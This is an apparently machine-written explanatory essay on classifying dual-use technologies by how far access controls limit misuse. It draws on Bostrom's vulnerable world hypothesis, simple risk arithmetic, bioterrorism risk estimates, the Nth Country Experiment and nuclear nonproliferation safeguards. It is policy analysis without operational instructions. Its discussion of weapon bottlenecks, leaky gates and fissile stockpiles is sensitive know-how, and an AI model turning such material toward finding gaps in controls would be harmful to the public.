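# Classifying dual-use technologies by how far control of access limits misuse

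## What do the white, grey and black balls stand for?

The white, grey and black balls come from a metaphor for technological progress in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and its colour stands for its effect on the civilization that draws it. White balls are beneficial. Grey balls come in many shades and are either moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, the rest grey and none black, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than any particular care. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

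Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. A black ball for humanity would have to destroy the civilization that invents it, and history has no example so far. The inventions that let Europeans extend their power across the oceans were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and he allows that one could call this a black-ball event for them. It doesn't meet the stricter definition because those peoples had not invented the technology that ruined them.

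*How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a later essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe, describes grey balls slightly differently, as a mix of good and bad whose net effect is hard to estimate. Under either description, a ball's colour depends on the technology's effects, not on who can get hold of it.

Control of access does matter in Bostrom's examples. Nuclear weapons are his main grey ball, and they turned out grey largely because hardly anyone can make one. This suggests an "access reading" of the colours, which sorts technologies by whether governments, firms or laboratories can keep the dangerous ones out of most people's hands, and whether doing so would be enough. Bostrom does not define the colours this way. The access reading extrapolates from a few of his remarks, and it sometimes gives a technology a different colour from his.

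### Dual use and gates

The access reading matters most for dual-use technologies, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A government could simply ban a technology that had no good use. The hard cases are technologies that many people want for good reasons and a few want for bad ones.

Export law defines the term more narrowly. The summary of the European Union's 2021 export-control regulation on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military purposes. The American definition, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security under the heading *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations), also includes uses related to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens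 (2026) looked for the origin of the phrase and found nothing earlier than a 1993 text. According to that text, how feasible it is to control a dual-use item, and what the control would cost, depend on how many other applications the item has. For example, a chemical with three industrial customers is easier to monitor than one that every factory buys.

Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens also warn against drawing moral conclusions from the label "dual use", which describes what people could do with a technology. Whether a particular use is acceptable depends on who is using the technology, for what purpose and in what circumstances, so the label alone is not enough to decide who should have access.

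A gate is anything that limits who can use a technology, such as guarded material, a licence, an export control or a vetted customer account. The EU's export control system is typical. It requires an authorisation to export any item on a list that runs from nuclear materials to computers, sensors and lasers. Exporters have to tell the authorities the end-user, the destination country and the intended use, and keep detailed records for five years. An individual authorisation covers one end-user and lasts at most two years. A gate like this works best at a bottleneck, a scarce input that every user needs, because without one the authorities have to monitor everything at once.

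### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes" is about a weapon with no bottleneck, but it starts from real events. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk because he was annoyed, and on the way he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce.

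Bostrom changes only that last fact. He imagines that passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass is enough to set off a nuclear explosion, and that Szilard realises this.

Szilard's first thought would be secrecy, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea. Meanwhile physics advances, and what took a genius in 1933 soon takes only an inventive student. So Szilard goes to Einstein and they write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality, where the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. In the thought experiment, the government tries to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure facilities, but it cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Physics departments close, and some of the physicists who have lost their field work out the reason. Some of those tell a colleague to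 show that they are in the know, or publish because they think the ban is wrong. Employees at the government laboratories let information slip, spies carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries discover it themselves. Bostrom notes that when many people can each reveal something independently, the chance that at least one of them will do so approaches certainty as their number grows.

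The alternative is to remove the materials. Bostrom thinks the political will for that would probably appear only after a few cities had been destroyed. Even then, nobody could eliminate metal, because almost everything depends on it. A government could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. It could also seize batteries and magnets, but some people would already have hidden theirs.

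Bostrom assumes that in any large population someone will be willing to do almost any destructive thing, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion, a plan for extortion or plain curiosity. He calls those who would cause mass destruction even if they would lose a great deal themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Together they could bring down civilization without even knowing of one another, for example if a few hundred of them each destroyed one city. The colour of a ball depends heavily on how many such people it would take, and on how that number falls as the harm each can do rises.

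In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass. The authorities summarily execute anyone found with forbidden materials, pay informants, raid homes and monitor everybody continuously. In the pessimistic scenario, the state collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. If a society later relearned how to make sheet glass and generators, it would be able to build the bomb again.

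Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives some reasons not to dismiss the story too quickly on the grounds that physics does not work like this. One is that the energy in a nuclear weapon is cheap. A kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over four trillion joules, and that much electricity costs roughly $50,000 at a wholesale price of about five cents per kilowatt-hour. The expense of a bomb must therefore come from something else, and nobody could have known in advance how large it would be. Nielsen also discusses whether any simple, catastrophic arrangement of matter would have occurred by accident long ago. It might not have, because random processes produce only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, even over billions of years, whereas a person who knows the science can look in the right place.

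This means that our not having stumbled on an easy bomb is weaker evidence against one than it seems. According to Bostrom, people in 1933 could not have known whether such a bomb was possible until somebody did the research. None of this is evidence that an easy bomb exists, and Nielsen does not suggest that one is likely.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless by then the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

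That condition is the present state of the world, and Bostrom gives it three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. There is no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
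3. Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

The "semi" in "semi-anarchic" reflects that anarchy comes in degrees. Even well-run states, which forbid and punish murder, fail to prevent some murders. The world can tolerate that failure rate, but it could not if each murderer had a bomb.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation". An event qualifies if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or as cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. By comparison, the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when a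 danger would justify drastic remedies, such as mass surveillance or something close to a world government. He thinks that even people who dislike those remedies would accept them to prevent disasters well short of extinction.

Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the claim applies only while the world remains in the default condition, which it might leave in time. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks that whether the hypothesis is true is the wrong question, and would ask instead how vulnerable the world is at a given moment. On his account, the great powers in 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of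 the world's resources. He believes that bioengineering now puts world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of much smaller actors. Nielsen's question seems better, and it suits a classification by access, because how far control of access limits misuse also changes with time and circumstances.

### Sorting the balls by access

Two of Bostrom's remarks support the access reading. Just after the "easy nukes" thought experiment, he observes that an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult to produce. He then writes, "We pulled out a gray ball that time." The explosion is as powerful as in the thought experiment, so in this comparison the ball is grey rather than black because most people cannot get the ingredients.

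Bostrom's other remark comes in a list of possible countermeasures, where he calls restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure "a great way to mitigate some kinds of (gray-ball) threats". He says it does not help where too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or where the ingredients are already everywhere when somebody has the dangerous idea. His example is again the glass, metal and batteries. So he connects grey balls with dangers that restricting access can contain, and his clearest example of a black ball is a danger that such restrictions would not contain, but he does not define the colours this way.

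Made into a rule, it has three outcomes:

| Colour on the access reading | Harm from misuse if anyone can use the technology | Harm from misuse behind the best feasible gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | Tolerable | No gate needed |
| Grey | Not tolerable | Tolerable |
| Black | Not tolerable | Still not tolerable |

The atomic bomb is grey under this rule and the glass bomb is black. Matches are a reasonable example of a white ball. People commit arson with them, and shops sell them to almost anyone.

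Matches also show how the rule can depart from Bostrom's definitions. Fire clearly has both good and bad effects, which would make it grey under his definitions. The access reading makes it white because societies can tolerate open access, partly because they spend so much on fire safety. Nielsen puts American spending on it at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, including better materials, compliance with fire codes and fire detection systems. Almost none of that effort goes into restricting who may own matches.

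The two schemes also classify some black balls differently. Bostrom says that targeted measures can give partial protection against some black balls, and his examples are controls on access: background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, licences for amateur genetic engineering, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of a machine that anyone can buy. He also imagines a black-ball technology that only specialists with the right equipment can use for its first few years, so that screening them would gain time. If these controls were good enough, the technology would be grey on the access reading for as long as they worked, but Bostrom would still call it black. His list also includes black balls whose danger doesn't depend on wide access, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever great power strikes first. Keeping such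 a weapon away from private citizens would not reduce the main danger.

The rule depends heavily on what counts as "feasible", which depends partly on institutions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation, as well as to the difficulty of making the material. If governments had sold enriched uranium openly, the ball would have been a good deal darker, even though the physics would have been the same. His definition already partly reflects this, since a black ball destroys civilization "by default", meaning in a world with weak policing and weak global governance. But he holds that background fixed when he assigns the colours, whereas on the access reading it helps determine them.

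The definition of a feasible gate needs a limit, or every ball could become grey. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, so that the police can intercept anybody who starts to prepare an attack. If that were a feasible gate, even the glass bomb might count as grey. Bostrom lists surveillance separately from restrictions on access, and it makes sense to follow him, because a gate keeps people from getting the means, while this kind of surveillance lets the police stop them once they have the means and begin to act. "Feasible" should also refer only to gates that existing institutions could run, or could set up before the harm arrives.

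Whether a technology is a black ball also depends on its physical surroundings. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Ordinary fires would not burn there, and its inhabitants might never have seen one. Yet anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight. The magnesium would take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread the fire across the surface, so on that planet something close to a match is a black ball. Similarly, Nielsen says that whether a molecule could cause a pandemic on Earth depends partly on what immune systems can already fight off.

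Facts about the technology can't settle the remaining term, "tolerable". Anything that would cross Bostrom's threshold of devastation is surely intolerable, but governments restrict many things that fall far below it, and a lower threshold makes more technologies grey or black. Most governments would call a weapon intolerable if anyone could build it at home, access controls couldn't stop it and it killed ten thousand people a year. That would make it black on the access reading, even though its annual death toll would be less than a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's threshold.

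## How do harm per use, ease of use and number of users decide the colour?

Whether a weapon could devastate civilization depends on how much harm one use does, how many people could use it, and how many of them would want to. Bostrom combines these factors in his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, which his "easy nukes" example illustrates. A technology creates one if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, with the world in its default condition, the apocalyptic residual (the people who would want to cause such destruction) would be extremely likely to devastate civilization.

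A technology that does more harm per use can be harder to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom shows this with three invented cases. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which is clearly a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not quite qualify, because the great majority of cities could escape destruction, although a well-resourced terrorist organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill works for a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. This does qualify, and he expects that some group would probably destroy civilization within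 a few years. The bomb and the agent take the same effort, so the verdicts differ only because the agent does more harm per use.

### Counting the attackers

Bostrom makes this argument in words, but three quantities are enough to put it in numbers:

- *N* is the number of people able to use the technology.
- *p* is the share of them who would use it for mass killing.
- *D* is the number of deaths per use.

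Ease of use mainly affects *N*, since more people have access to a kitchen sink than to a laboratory. The expected number of attacks is *Np*, and the expected number of deaths is *NpD*. If people decide independently of one another, the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. So let *p* be one in a million, and suppose that every attempt succeeds. In a world of 8 billion people, Bostrom's threshold of devastation, 15 per cent of the population, is 1.2 billion deaths.

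A "city bomb" that kills a million people each time would cause devastation after about 1,200 attacks. For that many attackers to exist, about 1.2 billion people must have access. That is 15 per cent of humanity, the same as the share who would die, because with these numbers each person who gains access adds one expected death.

A single attack with a "doomsday agent" would reach the threshold. The chance of at least one such attack reaches 50 per cent when about 693,000 people have access, which is fewer than one person in 10,000. If everybody had access, there would be about 8,000 attackers, and they would reach the threshold with a weapon that killed 150,000 people per attack.

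### A tight gate and a leaky one

Suppose a gate admits only 10,000 insiders. The expected number of attackers among them is 0.01, which means roughly a 1 per cent chance of any. If the gate leaks and lets through 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it admits another 8 million people, including about eight attackers.

The leaky gate stops 99.9 per cent of people, but the city bomb attacks it lets through still kill about 8 million. That would be among the worst events in history, but it is less than 1 per cent of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. With the doomsday agent, the same gate leaves a 99.97 per cent chance of devastation. So if "tolerable" means only "short of devastation", the leaky gate makes the city bomb grey but leaves the doomsday agent black. Only the tight gate could make the doomsday agent grey, and only for someone willing to accept a 1 per cent risk of devastation.

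The leaky gate is probably worse than this calculation suggests, because people who want to attack have the most reason to try to get through. If they were ten times as likely as others to succeed, there would be about 80 attackers instead of eight. Screening can have the opposite effect on insiders, pushing their *p* below that of the general population.

### Why halving the number of attackers achieves little

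Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, which would lower *p*. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be, and the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to many thousands. He suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude (a log-uniform distribution). If a technology would let an average person kill at least a million people, the number that person could kill may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

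Halving the residual then helps only if the number of attackers required is between half the residual and all of it. With 8,000 potential attackers, that means between 4,000 and 8,000. On a logarithmic scale, this band is about 8 per cent of the range from 1 to 8,000, which agrees with Bostrom's figure.

The table gives the chance of devastation for each of his five levels of harm, keeping the assumptions of the worked example.

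| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Open access (8,000 attackers expected) | Residual halved (4,000) | Leaky gate (8) | Tight gate (0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 million | 120 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 million | 12 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 2 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | Under 0.1% |
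| Everyone | 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1% |

Partial gates are limited for the same reason. The expected number of attackers depends only on the product *Np*, so a gate that keeps out half of users has the same effect as a reform that halves the residual. Each tenfold cut in access makes roughly one more row of the table safe. But a gate can sometimes cut access by a factor of a thousand or more, and nobody knows how to reduce hatred or delusion by that much. If the five rows are equally likely, the leaky gate removes a little under 60 per cent of the risk and the tight gate nearly all of it.

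How much weight this deserves depends on the log-uniform assumption, which Bostrom offers only as an arguable starting point. The assumption suits a technology that nobody has invented yet. Once people know roughly how much harm a particular technology can do, only one row of the table applies, and in that row modest access controls may be sufficient or nearly useless.

### How long a civilization would last

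The arithmetic so far leaves out time. The physician John Sotos (2017) included it in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long civilizations, on Earth or elsewhere, survive once many of their members can end them. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that hold such a technology, and *P* is the chance that each holder triggers it in a given year, through malice, folly or accident. *E* corresponds to *N* for the doomsday agent, and *P* is a yearly version of *p*. The chance that civilization lasts *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, so doubling the number of holders halves the time.

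For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about 2, meaning the leaders of the United States and Russia. The median reaches 1,000 years only if the yearly chance for each leader is at most 0.035 per cent. For biotechnology, he imagines that someone discovers a genetic technique capable of ending civilization, and he estimates how many people could exploit it by counting the names on relevant papers in the medical database PubMed. From 2008 to 2015, about 1.56 million names appeared on papers indexed under "genetic techniques", and nearly 180,000 of them appeared on five or more.

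If 10,000 people had the capability, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a given year, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but the risk would reach 1 per cent after ten years. If all 180,000 of the more prolific authors had it, the median would be about 39 years. These figures assume that *E* stays constant. If *E* grew by 2 per cent a year, the 700 years would shorten to about 135 under Sotos's correction for growth.

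Effective defences would lower *E*, but Sotos doubts they would arrive in time. Against a contagious agent, people would have to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them, all before the agent took hold.

Sotos assumes that the technology always works and that its first use ends civilization. Cooper's earlier model, which Sotos generalises, does not make the second assumption. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies about a thousand attacks in the first year, yet the population took 8,000 years on average to die out, probably because a much smaller population contains far fewer attackers and can regrow between attacks. By Bostrom's threshold, though, devastation would come within days. How long a civilization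 survives in such models therefore depends heavily on what the modeller counts as its end.

### How many people would attack?

All these results depend on *p*, which nobody has measured. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) found surprisingly little discussion of who would do so if they had the means. History suggests that such people are rare. According to the online course unit *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, few terrorists have considered using biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them.

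In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) studied terrorists who might want to destroy humanity or cause civilization to collapse. They found that these terrorists' ambitions had far exceeded their capabilities, and judged the chance of terrorism causing harm on that scale to be extremely low in the near to medium term. But they consider it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful would decide to exterminate humanity.

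They are more reassuring about groups, because the members of a group usually have to share the motive, and few ideologies lead to it. Their main candidates are the beliefs that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, that nature would be better off without people, and that ending all life is the way to end suffering. This matters for "moderately easy bio-doom", which takes a team of five. Anyone in the residual could try to use a technology that works for one person alone, but only those who can find or recruit partners could use one that needs a team.

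As evidence that some team would do it, Bostrom says that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) reviews some reasons for doubt. Juergensmeyer interviewed members of Aum and concluded that they hoped to survive an apocalypse and hold power in Japan afterwards, not to kill everyone. Meggitt warned that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" leads to false positives, since groups often use apocalyptic language to recruit members or gain bargaining power.

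These are good objections to counting every doomsday cult as a would-be destroyer of humanity. They weaken the idea of a Type-1 vulnerability less, because it does not require anyone to want extinction. A group that wanted power or revenge could release an agent that killed far more people than the group intended. The city bomb would also attract extortionists and people with a grudge, so *p* is probably higher for it than for the doomsday agent. Bostrom points to hackers who disable city services for ransom, but accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

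*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify these factors. It estimates the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is that about 89,000 people have the ability to do so without help from future AI systems. The share who would try in a given year is about 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million among other science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 per million among everyone else. Together these imply about a 1 per cent chance of an attempt each year. About one attempt in five would start an epidemic, which would kill around 2.5 million people.

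A 1 per cent yearly chance spread over 89,000 people is about one in ten million each, the same figure as in Sotos's example. If every attempt ended civilization, Sotos's formula would give a median survival time of about 70 years. Righetti instead calculates about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Both calculations use the same number of capable people and the same willingness, so nearly all of the difference comes from the harm per use.

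Righetti's figures for intent are very uncertain. Comparing bioterrorism with attempts to assassinate American presidents gives about 0.1 per million a year, and past cases of terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic weapon give about 0.01. Some answers in a survey of experts and forecasters were as high as 100 per million, though Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. Public records also miss cases. They include roughly one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists believe more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

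### When the assumptions fail

A further problem with estimating *p* from history is that the past record reflects how hard these weapons have been to make. Righetti notes that people are less likely to spend a year on a project with a 1 per cent chance of success than three months on one with a 20 per cent chance. Making a technology easier would therefore raise *p* as well as *N*. Expertise and motive may also go together, because specialists are more aware of what is possible. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, for example, was an anthrax researcher. For these reasons, the rarity of past attempts is fairly good evidence about weapons that remain difficult to make, but much weaker evidence about easy ones.

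The assumption that people act independently matters mainly for the chance of at least one attack. If people influence one another, the attacks may come in clusters, but the expected number is still *Np*. Suppose that in most periods hardly anyone wants to kill on this scale, and *p* is one in a billion, but that in one period out of ten an ideology or a wave of imitation raises *p* to one in 100,000. The average is still about one in a million, so the leaky gate still lets through eight attackers per period on average. But the chance of at least one attack in a period is about 11 per cent, instead of 99.97 per cent if people act independently. The difference shrinks over many periods, because a bad period eventually comes.

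There is some evidence for such waves. Righetti cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five to more than 15 a year during the 2010s, and studies suggesting that media reports of suicides and mass shootings lead to imitation. But the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State think more about biological weapons.

If a share *s* of attempts succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is *Nps*, and *s* can be very small where an attacker has to get many things right. Someone with an even chance at each of ten independent steps completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, but with three steps the chance is one in eight. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological attacks as a chain of this kind. They found that if an attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though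 weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps fell, weak actors could quickly become the more likely source. Greater ease of use can therefore increase the danger abruptly, because removing a few steps can give a realistic chance of success to a very large number of people who previously had almost none.

*D* is not a fixed number either. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) draws on earlier findings that deaths from chemical and biological terrorism follow a power law, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. If that holds, the rare largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths, so the harm from a typical attack is a poor guide to a technology's colour. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it naive to extrapolate the pattern to billions of deaths, because all the data come from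 much smaller attacks.

Finally, the arithmetic leaves out how people would respond to the first attack. If devastation took 1,200 city bombs, governments would have some time to tighten control of access, reducing *N*, and people could leave the cities, reducing *D*. Bostrom expects the first attack also to raise *p*, because everyone would then have the idea in mind, and it isn't clear whether this would outweigh the reductions in *N* and *D*. The doomsday agent would leave no time for either response, so control of access would have to prevent the first attack.

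## Why could access to nuclear weapons be controlled?

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon needs a workable design, enough fissile material, the skill and equipment to assemble a device, and a way to deliver it. Governments have been able to control access through the fissile material, because every bomb needs it and only a few kinds of industrial plant produce it. States can look for, inspect and guard these plants.

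### Why the material is the bottleneck

The usual fissile materials in nuclear weapons are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, explains where both come from. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, whereas weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent. Enrichment is laborious because the isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1 per cent, so a plant has to repeat a tiny separation many times. Plutonium forms in a reactor when the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive.

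Few states have such plants. The appendix lists 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 states, and reprocessing plants in ten. Even a rich country can take decades to build one. Japan began work on its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and plans to start operating it in 2027.

But a weapons programme needs far less capacity than a power industry. The American plant at Eunice, which makes reactor fuel, has at least 250 times the capacity of North Korea's known enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Plants have also become easier to hide. Early ones used gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. All but two of those on the list now use centrifuges, which need much less of both, and laser enrichment may reduce both further. North Korea revealed the Yongbyon plant only in 2010, and analysts believe the country has at least one more. A determined state can therefore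 hide a plant for some years, but a private group would find it very hard to build one at all.

Controlling access to the other steps would do less to limit misuse. Assembly takes skilled people and good workshops, but many industries have both. Delivery is a serious obstacle for a state that wants to threaten a distant rival. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has about 60 warheads but find no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile. Delivery is much less of an obstacle for terrorists, who could use a truck.

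### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get a nuclear bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to talk about the "Nth country problem", since any number of others might follow. To find out how far such a country could get, the Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, set out in 1964 to test whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources alone (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

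The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has described the experiment. The laboratory chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations even if the nation built only a few. They could use published literature and get unclassified help with computing, but had to avoid all contact with classified work. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions.

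The project took three years instead of the one the laboratory had expected. It required about three person-years of work and ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing government agencies before anyone told them whether the design would have worked. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the project's report, eventually said that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson and Selden had chosen a harder design than they needed, partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers at the time pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results.

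Secrecy about design would therefore not have kept a competent state from getting the bomb. The experiment is weaker evidence about what smaller or less capable groups could do. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research to draw on, but they never built anything. Frank thought stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that real understanding was much harder to transfer. This is the problem of tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and that written instructions do not convey.

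Still, the costs in the project's report suggest that the main difficulty was making the plutonium. The design took three person-years. The plant for the plutonium would have cost about $60 million, plus roughly $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Those sums would be about ten times as large in today's money. Most of the expense is in the material, which helps to resolve Nielsen's puzzle about why a bomb costs so much when the energy in it is so cheap.

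The United States government still censors most of the experiment's results. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation, but finds it hard to dispute that design information deserves special protection too. That seems right, because the lack of a design would be one of the few obstacles left for a group that had stolen enough material, and the group would probably not have a national laboratory to help.

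### The treaty, the inspectors and the export lists

The first attempt at control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, was more ambitious than what followed. It would have given the United Nations control of the technology itself. Trager (2022) recounts in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the plan failed and that the Soviet Union would not accept its strict monitoring and sanctions. States eventually agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and which 191 states have joined.

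The treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' summary in *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), they also promise to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they can share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Trager notes that letting a few states keep a technology gives them a reason to stop it from spreading.

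The treaty is workable because it controls only the few things that are a bottleneck to making a nuclear weapon. Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, observe that fibre optics, steel and screws can all play a part in a weapon, but the treaty doesn't control them. It covers uranium, thorium and plutonium, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissile material. Two of these researchers work for a fusion company and argue that fusion plants should stay outside the treaty, so a narrow reading suits them, but the treaty's own wording supports it.

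The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their promises under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every party without nuclear weapons has to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and 178 had such agreements in force by September 2021. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors visit to measure whether the amount present matches the declaration. Inspections are meant to make it likely that other states will find out in time to act if a government takes the material, since inspectors can't physically prevent it.

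Accounting of this kind misses material that nobody declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty with a safeguards agreement, had been running a secret weapons programme. Partly in response, the IAEA drew up the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. It extends the agency's reach to undeclared fuel-cycle activities and makes it easier for inspectors to take environmental samples at other sites. A state has to agree to it separately.

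Export controls cover the equipment. The Zangger Committee, a group of 39 exporting countries, keeps a "trigger list" of reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and their key components, so called because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, keeps a very similar list and a separate one of dual-use items. Dual-use items are harder to license than reactors because most of the buyers are innocent, so officials have to judge the buyer and the stated purpose.

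### Guarding what already exists

Inspection and export control slow the production of new material, but there is already a great deal of it in the world. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, gives these estimates for the beginning of 2025:

| Tonnes | Total | In weapons or available for them | Under international safeguards or monitoring |
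| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | About 8 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 165 |

International safeguards and monitoring therefore cover slightly less than a tenth of the total. The nuclear-armed states hold the rest and guard it themselves. Control of access has to be extremely tight, because a bomb needs only several kilograms of material. Losing 0.1 per cent of the total would mean losing 1.8 tonnes.

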